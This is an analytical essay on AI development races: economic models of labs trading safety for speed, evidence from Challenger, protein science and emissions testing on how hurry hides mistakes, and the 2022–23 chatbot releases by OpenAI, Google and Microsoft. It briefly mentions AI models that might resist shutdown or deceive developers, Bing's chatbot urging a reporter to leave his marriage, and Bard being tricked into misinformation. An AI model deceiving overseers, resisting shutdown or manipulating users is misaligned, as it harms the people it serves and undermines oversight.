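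The lone team in the 2013 model chooses total safety, but the monopolist in this model keeps adding risk until the extra profit no longer justifies the added danger to its own business. The comparison weakens both sides' positions in the 2015 dispute, because a second lab adds danger and a single lab would still take more risk than the public might want.

Two things can push the firms past the limit:

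- **Slow news.** If it takes long enough for a firm to learn that its rival has stopped, stopping alone is pointless, and both firms may race until disaster is certain.
- **Doubt.** If each firm thinks the other is very likely to be the kind that never stops, the race always ends in disaster, even when both would in fact have been willing to stop.

When firms doubt each other's willingness to stop, learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. In the paper's worked example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes 2.5 units of time on average to arrive, the firms can still stop together. If the delay falls to one unit, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither does and they race to disaster. Below about 0.6 units, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and let the rival follow. The exact figures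 apply only to this example, but the temptation to wait and see is real.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written a month later, lets firms pause and restart. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as the most advanced AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that limit, disaster arrives at a rate *λ*, which can grow as the AI gets further past it. The firms can race at full speed or advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

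Say that a firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. If *λ* is constant, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

- **Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)**, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint isn't. Even when both firms race, the extra growth is worth more to them than the risk costs.
- **Above (1 − *g*)*α***, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times isn't. The danger is so great that the leader would ease off even against a rival that never will.
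- **In between**, both are equilibria. Each firm would prefer that both slow down, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to race.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Trust and agreements could do the most good in the middle range, because the firms there already want the same thing.

More danger leads to more caution because the firms share the loss and so have a common interest in avoiding it. But they count only their own profits, so a risk could be small enough relative to those profits for them to race and still be far too large for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to society.

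Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm's new AI stays hidden for a time *L* before release, a firm that cheats on a slowdown can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. At intermediate risk, firms can sustain pacing only if *L* is short enough, and at low risk they can't sustain it however open they are. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could help by reporting on progress inside a lab.

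This is almost the opposite of the 2013 result, in which teams were safest when they knew nothing about each other, because these firms can respond to what they learn. Knowing who is ahead can lead a lab to take risks, but a lab also needs information about its rivals to know whether a slowdown is holding. An evaluator might provide that information without revealing too much about who is ahead, by confirming that a lab was keeping to an agreed pace but not disclosing exactly how capable its newest model was.

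### More labs with less to spend on safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled labs that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more labs, each lab spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI, for the firm that does it, turns from positive to negative. Firms still race above that number. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that a firm that drops out suffers from a catastrophe just as much as one that stays in, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

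Tan's *The Suicide Region* reaches a similar conclusion about governments. The usual theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that people will wait when a project might fail badly, because they can keep their money in the meantime. In Tan's model, the United States and China face a disaster that would hit both countries whichever one caused it, so neither can protect itself by waiting.

This may be the best formal description of Altman's argument for founding OpenAI, which was that AI was coming anyway. Bueno de Mesquita also offers a less cynical explanation of why lab leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. They may want rules because the rules would also bind their rivals.

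In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also raises the risk when there are more firms than the critical number, but with fewer firms it can lower the risk, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Limiting access to computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with only a few labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some promise in reducing the number of firms and in a cautious public lab. They also see some in a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly, since in their model this leads its rivals to slow down too.

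### Putting numbers on the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure how much of the labs' hurry comes from the prize. Gan models three labs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Going more slowly gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also means living with dangerous AI for longer.

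Gan took two starting figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: at full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. He then assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, and calculated how strongly the market would have to reward finishing early for them to do so. The model therefore estimates the incentive behind an assumed pace of racing, not the pace itself.

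The labs' reasoning comes down to how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before they will accept it. If one rule bound all of them, they would accept a month that cut the total hazard by 0.25%, which is just the cost of getting their profits a month later. A lab on its own wants a cut of 8.3%, about 33 times as much:

- 0.25 points are the same cost of delay.
- 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, the part that falls on its own business.
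- 7.5 points are the better odds of winning the prize by finishing early.

The results for different versions of the industry are:

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no reward for finishing early | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under one rule | 69 months | 6% |

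The race and the common rule are 69 percentage points apart, and the share of that gap due to the prize for speed depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 63 of the 69 points. If labs first have to count all of the danger they add, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, it accounts for 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%. The prize and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects, so it makes little sense to ask which one is responsible.

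Under the common rule, labs spend just 0.06% of their computing power on making AI more capable, which is close to stopping. If the rule can delay AI by a year at most, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

When a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will follow a firm that commits to caution. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they sometimes speed up when another lab holds back slightly.

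Similarly, if every lab has to raise its spending on safety research from 5% to 25%, racing labs use the extra protection to go faster, and the risk falls only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, won't slow the race.

Gan's result about openness is harder to reconcile with the DeepMind side of the argument. If every lab published its findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all of the extra danger its own research created. The labs would then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. Alexander and Bostrom had argued that openness would have the opposite effect. But all the labs in Gan's model understand the danger and want to survive it. Openness removes the advantage of secrecy among such labs, but it doesn't restrain careless ones like Alexander's Dr. Amoral, who isn't in the model. Gan also says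 that he has left out foreign rivals who could use the published work.

### What the results depend on

**The prize for being first.** In the 2013 model, the leader takes every precaution if there is no enmity between teams. In *Racing to Ruin*, if being ahead brings no reward, the two firms stop exactly where a monopolist would. So far the AI market has not been winner-takes-all, since several labs sell models of similar quality. But labs act on what they expect, and OpenAI's founders expected whoever controlled AGI to have enormous power.

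In these models, every lab would take a precaution that required no extra time or money. None of the models discussed in detail here gives a safer lab more customers or better recruits, so the race to the top that Amodei describes can't happen in them. This omission doesn't refute him, but his argument needs the reward for safety to be larger than the reward for speed. In most of these models, a lab would help by finding and publishing a way to make AI safe with less time or money, even if its rivals used part of the savings to go faster.

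Each lab ignores some of the harm it might do. In Han's model, developers can lose only what the racers have at stake, and in Gan's, each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. Even a rule that was ideal for all the labs together would leave out harm to the public. But shared danger can help, because labs that all face ruin have something to bargain about.

In some of these cases competition makes no difference to safety, either because disaster is so likely that every lab is careful anyway or because one lab is so far ahead that no rival can catch it by cutting corners. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can even delay releases, because firms sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experience. But firms may also release too early to get the advantage of being first, which is more likely when their technologies are similar, as those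 of today's leading labs are.

The models support the objection about starting a race, provided that labs expect a large prize for being first and must give up speed to be safe. They don't address the other objection, that hurried labs miss their own mistakes. In the 2013 model, a team that chooses *s* = 0.7 knows that it is running a 30% risk. A real team might wrongly believe that it had chosen 0.95. A lab without rivals could make that error too, so the model's perfect safety for a lone team is unrealistic. The DeepMind founders' objection about missed mistakes depends on whether a rival makes the error more likely or larger. A model in which teams know their level of risk can't show whether it does. Neither can an experiment on deliberate risk-taking, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unless the players can also misjudge the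 danger.

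## Whether hurried teams miss their own mistakes: experiments and other fields

DeepMind's founders reportedly believed that racing labs are worse at noticing their own mistakes. The formal models don't settle whether this is true, and most of the useful evidence comes from outside AI.

Hurry could hide a mistake in several ways:

- Some faults appear only after long use or in unusual conditions, so a team that stops testing early never sees them.
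- People who are watching a rival may ask whether their work is ahead and forget to ask whether it is sound.
- A lab that keeps its work secret from competitors also keeps it from outsiders who might find the fault.
- An engineer who asks for a delay is asking colleagues to risk losing the race, so doubts may go unspoken.
- When a team tolerates a small fault and nothing bad happens, a slightly larger one starts to look normal.

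A team that cuts tests short may know it is taking a risk. The other routes are harder to notice, because whoever makes the final decision may sincerely believe the work is safe.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber-like O-rings in a booster rocket had failed to seal a joint, and hot gas burned through the rocket's wall. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters had objected to launching in the cold weather forecast for the morning, but NASA's managers went ahead. A presidential commission described managers who broke their own rules under pressure to keep to a schedule.

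The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to confirm this, since she was looking for a case of organisational misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how NASA's records changed her mind. She examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that all three had followed NASA's rules. For example, the commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch restriction imposed after bad O-ring damage in 1985, which the commissioners took to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and approved an exception. Vaughan concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct".

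The mistake took years to develop. Engineers would find damaged O-rings after a flight and treat the damage as a sign of danger. They would then analyse it, sometimes make a repair, and classify the remaining risk as acceptable. When the next flight returned safely, it became a precedent for accepting somewhat worse damage. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* mentions one such repair, a heat-resistant putty that engineers used as an extra seal. Vaughan called the process "the normalization of deviance". The engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that the boosters were safe enough to fly.

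Vaughan also found evidence of several of the other routes. Everyone knew about the O-ring damage, but NASA's structure hid how serious it was. Pre-flight reviews began with thick packs of charts and day-long arguments. By the time they reached the top level, they had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts and contradictory data had been dropped. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure or anything". A manager on the booster project recalled that the rising launch rate had left his staff "getting buried under all this stuff". According to another interview, a manager had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because a booster with a failed parachute sank and cost money.

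Vaughan's study is strong evidence about how hurried people can lose sight of a danger, because she could follow almost ten years of decisions in documents written at the time. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens, since she studied NASA because a shuttle had exploded, and plenty of organisations presumably tolerate small faults without a disaster.

The case is also only loosely about competition. No rival was about to launch a shuttle of its own. NASA was in a hurry because its budget had been cut and it had promised frequent, cheap flights to keep the rest, though Vaughan does count competition for federal money and for supremacy in space among the causes. In 2003, again with no close rival, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of foam struck it during launch. An organisation can evidently develop this kind of blindness without a competitor, which counts against the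 view that a lone lab would be careful.

### The 2026 race experiment

An experiment can show how people behave in many races instead of one. In the study behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. (Han had also worked on the 2019 model in which safe developers lose out to unsafe ones.) Each participant played a company developing a new technology in competition with one other participant. The rules were:

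- In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
- If both choose Safe, each earns 1 point for the round. If both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of stopping at each further step, which makes nine rounds on average.
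- Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie share them.
- A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose all their points. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These payoffs strongly reward being slightly less safe than the other player. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe finish with 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player takes the whole prize with less than a 7% chance of a setback, and can expect about 103 points. If both choose Unsafe throughout, they can expect only about 27 each.

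Fernández Domingos and Han had made two main predictions before collecting their data, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but there was practically no difference. They also expected people who generally like risk to choose Unsafe more often, and found no clear sign of it. The 10% group, which they added later, did choose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. (A caption in the paper gives this difference the wrong way round, judging by the paper's own statistics.)

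They then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In the main analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others, which would make players seem to imitate each other. The statistical model that the researchers had planned in advance allows for differences between pairs. In that model, the figure drops to 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual standard for significance.

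The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step they were behind. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. In a simpler analysis that estimates a single effect of position for all situations, players also took more risks when ahead, though not significantly. These data could mean that falling behind drives unsafe development, but a replication would need to confirm it.

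Even a firm result would not have tested the founders' claim. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show that people took more risks than they would have taken alone. The screen also displayed each player's accumulated risk in every round, so nobody could overlook it. To test whether people fail to notice danger, an experiment would have to hide the risk, let players spend time uncovering it, and then ask them how safe they thought they were.

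### Guessing on less evidence

An earlier experiment meets the first two of those requirements. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) showed 260 people grids of 25 black tiles, each hiding either yellow or blue. Players turned over as many tiles as they liked and then guessed which colour was more common, winning or losing 15 cents depending on whether they were right. Turning over tiles took time, so players who gathered more evidence on each grid had time for fewer grids.

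Some participants played alone. Others played against the recorded guesses of an earlier participant and earned nothing on a grid if that person had already got it right, much as a scientist gets little credit for a discovery someone else has published.

Players with a competitor turned over 3.7 fewer tiles per grid and were 7 percentage points less likely to be right. In a harder version, where players had to solve a sum before each tile, competition again lowered accuracy by 7 points. There was no sign that competition made them solve the sums faster, which could have helped them stay accurate. Tiokhin and Derex had published their predictions and methods in advance, so this is stronger evidence than the patterns found afterwards in the 2026 race.

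A player who stops early can't tell which guesses are wrong, because the evidence is under tiles that are still face down. In that sense, competition did produce mistakes that people couldn't see at the time. But the players chose to look less, and they probably realised that this would make them less accurate. The reported results don't show that they were overconfident. *Adaptive Exploration Under Competitive Pressure* (2018) reports that people also adapted how much they explored in another game, where two players learn about the same options and compete to claim the best one. Both games suggest that people with a rival trade accuracy for speed fairly sensibly.

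The same trade can go badly wrong in a lab if the team or the executives above it treat a short test that found nothing as though it were a long one. NASA's two-page summaries made that kind of error more likely. A team that knows it ran only half of its tests can allow for what it might have missed.

### Rushed protein structures

Students playing for a few dollars may not behave like professionals with careers at stake. The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, looked at scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. They analysed 20,434 structures and measured three things:

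- **Competition.** They checked whether different teams had been working on an identical protein at the same time. Scientists also react to rivals who may not exist, so Hill and Stein estimated how promising each project had looked at the start by predicting its citations from facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and how many papers already mentioned it. Promising projects attract more rivals.
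- **Speed.** They counted the time between collecting the experimental data and depositing the structure.
- **Quality.** They combined three standard scores, which cover how fine the detail in the data is and how well the finished model fits.

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with proteins at the 10th. The promising ones had about a 10% chance of being in a race, against 6% for the others. Scientists finished the promising projects two and a half months sooner, on work that otherwise took nearly two years, and the quality of the results was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap was still about half a standard deviation among projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing promising projects can't explain most of it.

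Differences in size and complexity, which might make promising proteins harder to solve, accounted for only a tenth of the quality gap. For a better check, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. These groups have less reason to fear being beaten. The quality of their work also fell as projects became more promising, but much less steeply. Hill and Stein treat the difference between the two kinds of team, 0.4 standard deviations, as a cautious estimate of the harm done by competition.

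The structural genomics groups also deposited their work more than a year sooner on average, mostly without writing a paper first, and the work was at least as good. So finishing quickly didn't by itself make the work worse.

In a direct comparison, however, structures that had been in a race were no worse than the rest. Hill and Stein reply that actual races are a poor guide to how worried the scientists were at the time. Human proteins attract more rivals because of their medical value, and Hill and Stein use this difference to estimate that a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the chance of a race lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations. That is a large effect for such a small change. The estimate also assumes that human proteins are not harder to solve for some other reason, though judged by size they are slightly simpler.

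Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, which 309 structural biologists completed. Those who imagined that they almost certainly had a rival expected to finish their project in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined that nobody else was working on it. The group with a rival planned only 3.4% less checking overall, with somewhat larger cuts to repeating key experiments and running additional ones. Researchers in other fields gave similar answers.

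It is odd that people would give up a third of their time but almost none of their checks. They may have told the surveyors what they thought a good scientist should say. They may also have underestimated how much hurrying affects their work, which would be the kind of blindness the founders worried about. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

This happened even though the reward for winning was modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, a companion study by Hill and Stein (2023), found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. People who expect the first AGI to bring enormous power have far more reason to rush.

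The scientists responsible for the lost quality in the protein archive probably know about most of it, because they can see from their own scores when a structure is blurry. A footnote in Hill and Stein gives a clearer example of a missed mistake. Staff in AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine trial accidentally gave some volunteers half doses. Hill and Stein think extreme time pressure was the likely cause, but it is hard to be sure about a single error.

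Later researchers produced new versions of the same proteins that recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the improvements usually required completely new experiments, at a total cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Rushing is tolerable when someone can redo the work. A lab can usually correct a chatbot that gives bad answers, but it may not get a second attempt if it loses control of a superintelligence.

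### Hospitals and exhaust tests

Felgenhauer's *Competition for publication-based rewards* describes a theoretical model in which competition improves research. Researchers in the model can get a publishable result through honest experiments or manipulation. More competitors reduce each researcher's expected reward, so manipulation may no longer be worth the effort. This result depends on the reward shrinking as competitors arrive, whereas AI labs have seen their potential rewards grow.

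English hospitals are a well-known real-world example. From 2006 the National Health Service let patients choose where to go for planned treatment and paid hospitals fixed prices, so a hospital could attract patients by being better or quicker but not by being cheaper. Economists found that deaths after heart attacks then fell faster where hospitals had more competitors. Critics pointed out that people having a heart attack don't compare hospitals. Supporters answered that the death rate shows how well a hospital is run in general. Research on the 1990s, when hospitals also competed on price and patients had little information about quality, had linked more competition to shorter waits but more deaths.

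Many American states rely on private garages to test vehicle emissions, but drivers want to pass even if their cars pollute. Bennett et al. (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and other testing sites. Sites with more competitors were more likely to pass a car, and more likely to lose the customer if they failed it.

Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found the same problem when a state tightened its limits. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Engines don't become cleaner that quickly, so inspectors were probably adjusting the results. An inspector who does this knows the car should fail but hides it from the state. Bennett et al. also cite theoretical work suggesting that when customers want rules broken, a monopoly may be less corrupt than two competing firms. That gives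 some support to having a single lab, but for reasons unrelated to hurry.

| | Can customers judge quality? | Do they want it? | Is there a reward for finishing first? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Yes | No | Fewer deaths |
| Emissions tests | They see whether they passed | No, they want a pass | No | More lenient tests |
| Protein structures | Yes, from the archive's scores | Yes | Yes | Lower quality |

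The two periods in English hospitals suggest that it matters a lot whether customers can judge quality, but the protein archive shows that this isn't enough to stop competition from lowering it. Competition lowered the scores of protein structures even though other scientists can look them up, because credit goes to whoever finishes first. Hospitals aren't in such a race, so one that takes another year to improve its heart unit may lose some patients in the meantime but can win them back.

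### How AI labs compare

AI labs resemble the post-2006 hospitals with respect to faults that customers soon notice, such as broken code. Competition could well make labs more careful about these faults, although the advantage of releasing a model first gives them a reason to hurry.

Labs are more like the garages when it comes to the dangers that worried DeepMind's founders. A customer can't tell from using a model whether it would resist being shut down or deceive its developers, and specialists have trouble telling too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and "frequently off target". Most of the harm would fall on people other than the customer, as it does with smoke from a car that should have failed its test. Customers may even prefer a model with fewer safeguards if the safeguards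 make it slower or lead it to refuse their requests.

AI labs also seem to meet the conditions under which Hill and Stein expect their result to hold in other fields. Competitors must agree on which projects are valuable, coming second must carry a real penalty, and quality must come from steady work rather than lucky breakthroughs. Labs pursue much the same goals and fear being overtaken, but the third condition is less certain. Testing for faults probably meets it, since more hours of testing find more faults. Discovering how to control a superintelligence might depend on an insight that more time wouldn't guarantee.

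Outside evaluators could help a hurried lab see what it has missed, and several labs have begun to give them access. According to Vaughan, NASA's outside safety regulators were independent but inspected infrequently, and they heard about a problem only if NASA's own engineers had already decided it was serious. An evaluator who examines only what a lab thinks is worth examining will overlook the same problems as the lab.

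## ChatGPT and the release decisions that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google and Anthropic already had working chatbots and had chosen not to release them. Within four months both had reversed that decision, which makes this the clearest case of AI labs changing their behavior because of what a rival did.

### Why Google and Anthropic held back

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described the company's chatbot LaMDA as an early version of ChatGPT on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026. One Google engineer who talked to LaMDA thought it was sentient. In 2022 Google let the public try a restricted form of it in an app named AI Test Kitchen, but Pichai said the version he saw inside the company was "a lot more toxic" and that Google couldn't have released it then. Google had not yet fully trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which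 people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with this method, which safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had developed together. Anthropic notes that people who work on AI safety still argue about whether the method was "really" safety research, since it also makes models more commercially valuable. If it was, safety work helped make a chatbot fit for release and so helped start the rush that followed. In Gan's model of the race, labs similarly use extra protection to go faster.

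Google's executives have given more than one reason for the delay. Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, an employee asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google's models were just as good, but that a release could damage Google's reputation, so the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report relayed by TechYes (2022). In October 2023 Google's search chief, Prabhakar Raghavan, told a court that releasing the technology had been "not quite yet responsible", because it got facts wrong and could be toxic.

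Raghavan was a witness in an antitrust trial, and the US Justice Department had a less flattering explanation. Alba and Nylen (2023) reported in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* that the department argued Google was far ahead and held back its chatbot for fear of losing its monopoly in search. Both sides had a case to win. The department needed to show that Google had harmed consumers, and Google needed a respectable reason for being slow. The staff meeting is probably better evidence, although the executives there were also defending themselves. A famous company loses more than a start-up does when its product generates something vile or false, and that can make it careful whether or not it cares much about the public.

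Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022. In March 2023 it wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research first, and had begun releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV in February 2026, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had released a chatbot, he saw no further reason to wait. He thinks the delay probably gave the world a few extra months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

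That cost makes the explanation easier to believe. A 2023 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how governments and companies can make their intentions credible, and discussed the delay as an example. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

### The rumour about Anthropic

OpenAI had a much better model than the one it released. On 24 August 2022, Altman and Greg Brockman showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates at his house, where it answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on an advanced biology test, according to ABS News Service. OpenAI meant to wait for GPT-4 before offering the public a chatbot, according to *Speedrun* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention featuring Karen Hao and Keach Hagey, who have written books about OpenAI and Altman. But a rumour spread within the company that Anthropic also had a chatbot and might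 release it soon. OpenAI's executives feared looking like copycats, so they decided to release a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an older model that still regularly made things up.

Mallaby tells much the same story in his biography of Hassabis. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, he reports that OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic did have such a product but was not about to release it.

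Judging by the podcast and the review, neither account names a decision-maker as its source. The podcast's narrator hedges the rumour with "allegedly". Mallaby didn't interview Altman, and the two accounts could go back to the same few people. When Brockman talked about the launch to Forbes in February 2023, he didn't mention Anthropic and said "none of us were that enamored" with ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, Altman wanted to beat competitors and see how people would use the tool, and some staff doubted that it was ready. Fear of a rival probably affected the timing. The rumour itself is plausible, but nobody involved confirms or denies it on the record in any of these accounts.

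Anthropic kept Claude private to avoid starting a race. If the story is right, this partly backfired, because OpenAI heard about Claude and was alarmed into starting one. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm has little reason to hold back if it doubts that its rival is willing to do the same. Anthropic didn't publish its explanation until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release and too late to reassure OpenAI.

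OpenAI's executives had the modest aim of showing the technology world that they had been first, much as Hill and Stein's biologists hurried for fear that someone else would publish the same protein. Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times report quoted by New Savanna (2023). The highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, and The Last Invention says OpenAI prepared its servers for that many. More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first five days.

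According to a passage quoted by Willison (2023), many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realise the launch had happened. That could mean managers bypassed the safety staff, or that nobody thought a "low-key research preview" of an older model needed their attention. None of these accounts identifies a safety test that OpenAI skipped. OpenAI also didn't release GPT-4 under its own name until March 2023, so the rumour didn't make it release everything it had.

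### Google's nine days

On a Friday shortly before Christmas 2022, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, called in four employees who had spent weeks preparing for an executive meeting about the safety of Google's products. He told them that the agenda had changed and that they would need new slides. Pichai had decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that the whole company's agenda had changed in nine days. Walker knew he would have to persuade the executives, who formed the Advanced Technology Review Council, to "throw off their customary caution and do as they were told".

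This is the most direct evidence in the episode that competition weakened a lab's precautions. The council, which normally reviewed technology with care, was to receive an instruction. However, the wording is the newspaper's, and its account of the meeting doesn't list any checks that the council gave up. The newspaper, drawing on more than 80 interviews, documents and recordings, reported that across the big technology companies worries about safety "were not ignored, but they were shunted aside".

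AI News (2023) reported in January that Pichai had also invited Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, back for meetings on AI strategy. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in early February and released it to the public in March. Bard's first promotional demonstration included the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken one in 2004, and astronomers noticed the error within a day or so.

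Fortune (2023) described the launch as rushed and bungled. The launch was a small but direct example of what DeepMind's founders feared, because anyone at Google could have checked the claim with a search engine and apparently nobody did. But one error can't prove that hurry was the cause, since companies with plenty of time publish mistakes too.

Bard's makers knew about its weaknesses. Jack Krawczyk, its product lead, told employees that such models "are not good at ensuring their text is fact-based" and asked why anyone thought search should be their first big use, according to Fortune (2023). By April a campaign group had found it easy to trick Bard into producing misinformation. Pichai spoke openly about the technology's shortcomings on 60 Minutes that month, in what Fortune (2023) called a PR offensive. Google's release of Bard with a known fault is closer to the formal models, in which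 a lab knowingly accepts more risk to keep up, than to a failure to notice the fault.

Google kept some of its caution. In October 2023 it was still offering AI-written search results only in the United States, India and Japan, to people who had opted in, with a warning attached. Its main search engine earned most of its money, so it had more to lose there. In Europe, regulators' privacy concerns forced Google to delay Bard in June 2023.

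Google also became less willing to share its research. Drawing on interviews with 11 current and former employees, the 2023 newspaper report *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* links the change to a wider reorganisation meant to launch products quickly. OpenAI's founders had hoped their example would make other labs more open. Alexander and Bostrom might have welcomed the secrecy, since they thought published research could help careless developers, but Google adopted it to protect its business.

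### Microsoft's chatbot

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. According to Briefly, the chatbot soon urged a New York Times reporter to end his marriage and stay with the chatbot for good. Microsoft found that long conversations were especially likely to confuse the chatbot and limited their length within days.

Microsoft was already adding OpenAI's technology to Bing by October 2022, according to ABS News Service, though the Bing release is often described as a reaction to ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and had wanted for years to take business from Google. ChatGPT's success may have made Microsoft hurry, but it would have been competing with Google anyway. The Bing release is therefore better evidence that a company chasing a market leader will release a faulty product than that ChatGPT changed any company's policy.

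It also weakens the idea that there would have been no competitive pressure if OpenAI had ignored the rumour, because Google would have faced a chatbot in a competing search engine within a few months. Pichai joked on Cheeky Pint that in some other universe Google probably shipped its chatbot "nine months later or something like that". If he meant nine months after ChatGPT's actual launch, competition brought Google's release forward by about five months.

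### Hassabis on a war footing

DeepMind had its own chatbot, Sparrow. In January 2023 Hassabis said it was about to enter a limited public test, according to The Decoder. That month he, Pichai and Dean signed a long statement on why Google worked on AI and what the risks were.

Hassabis was less measured in private, telling Mallaby that this was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". The *Book review* dates the remark to five months after ChatGPT's release, or about April 2023. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby remembered hearing it right after the launch, when ChatGPT was going viral. On either date, Hassabis was describing events as they happened, so the remark is firmer evidence of his state of mind than his recollections of 2015 are. It shows that he felt under attack, but he didn't say that DeepMind should test its models less.

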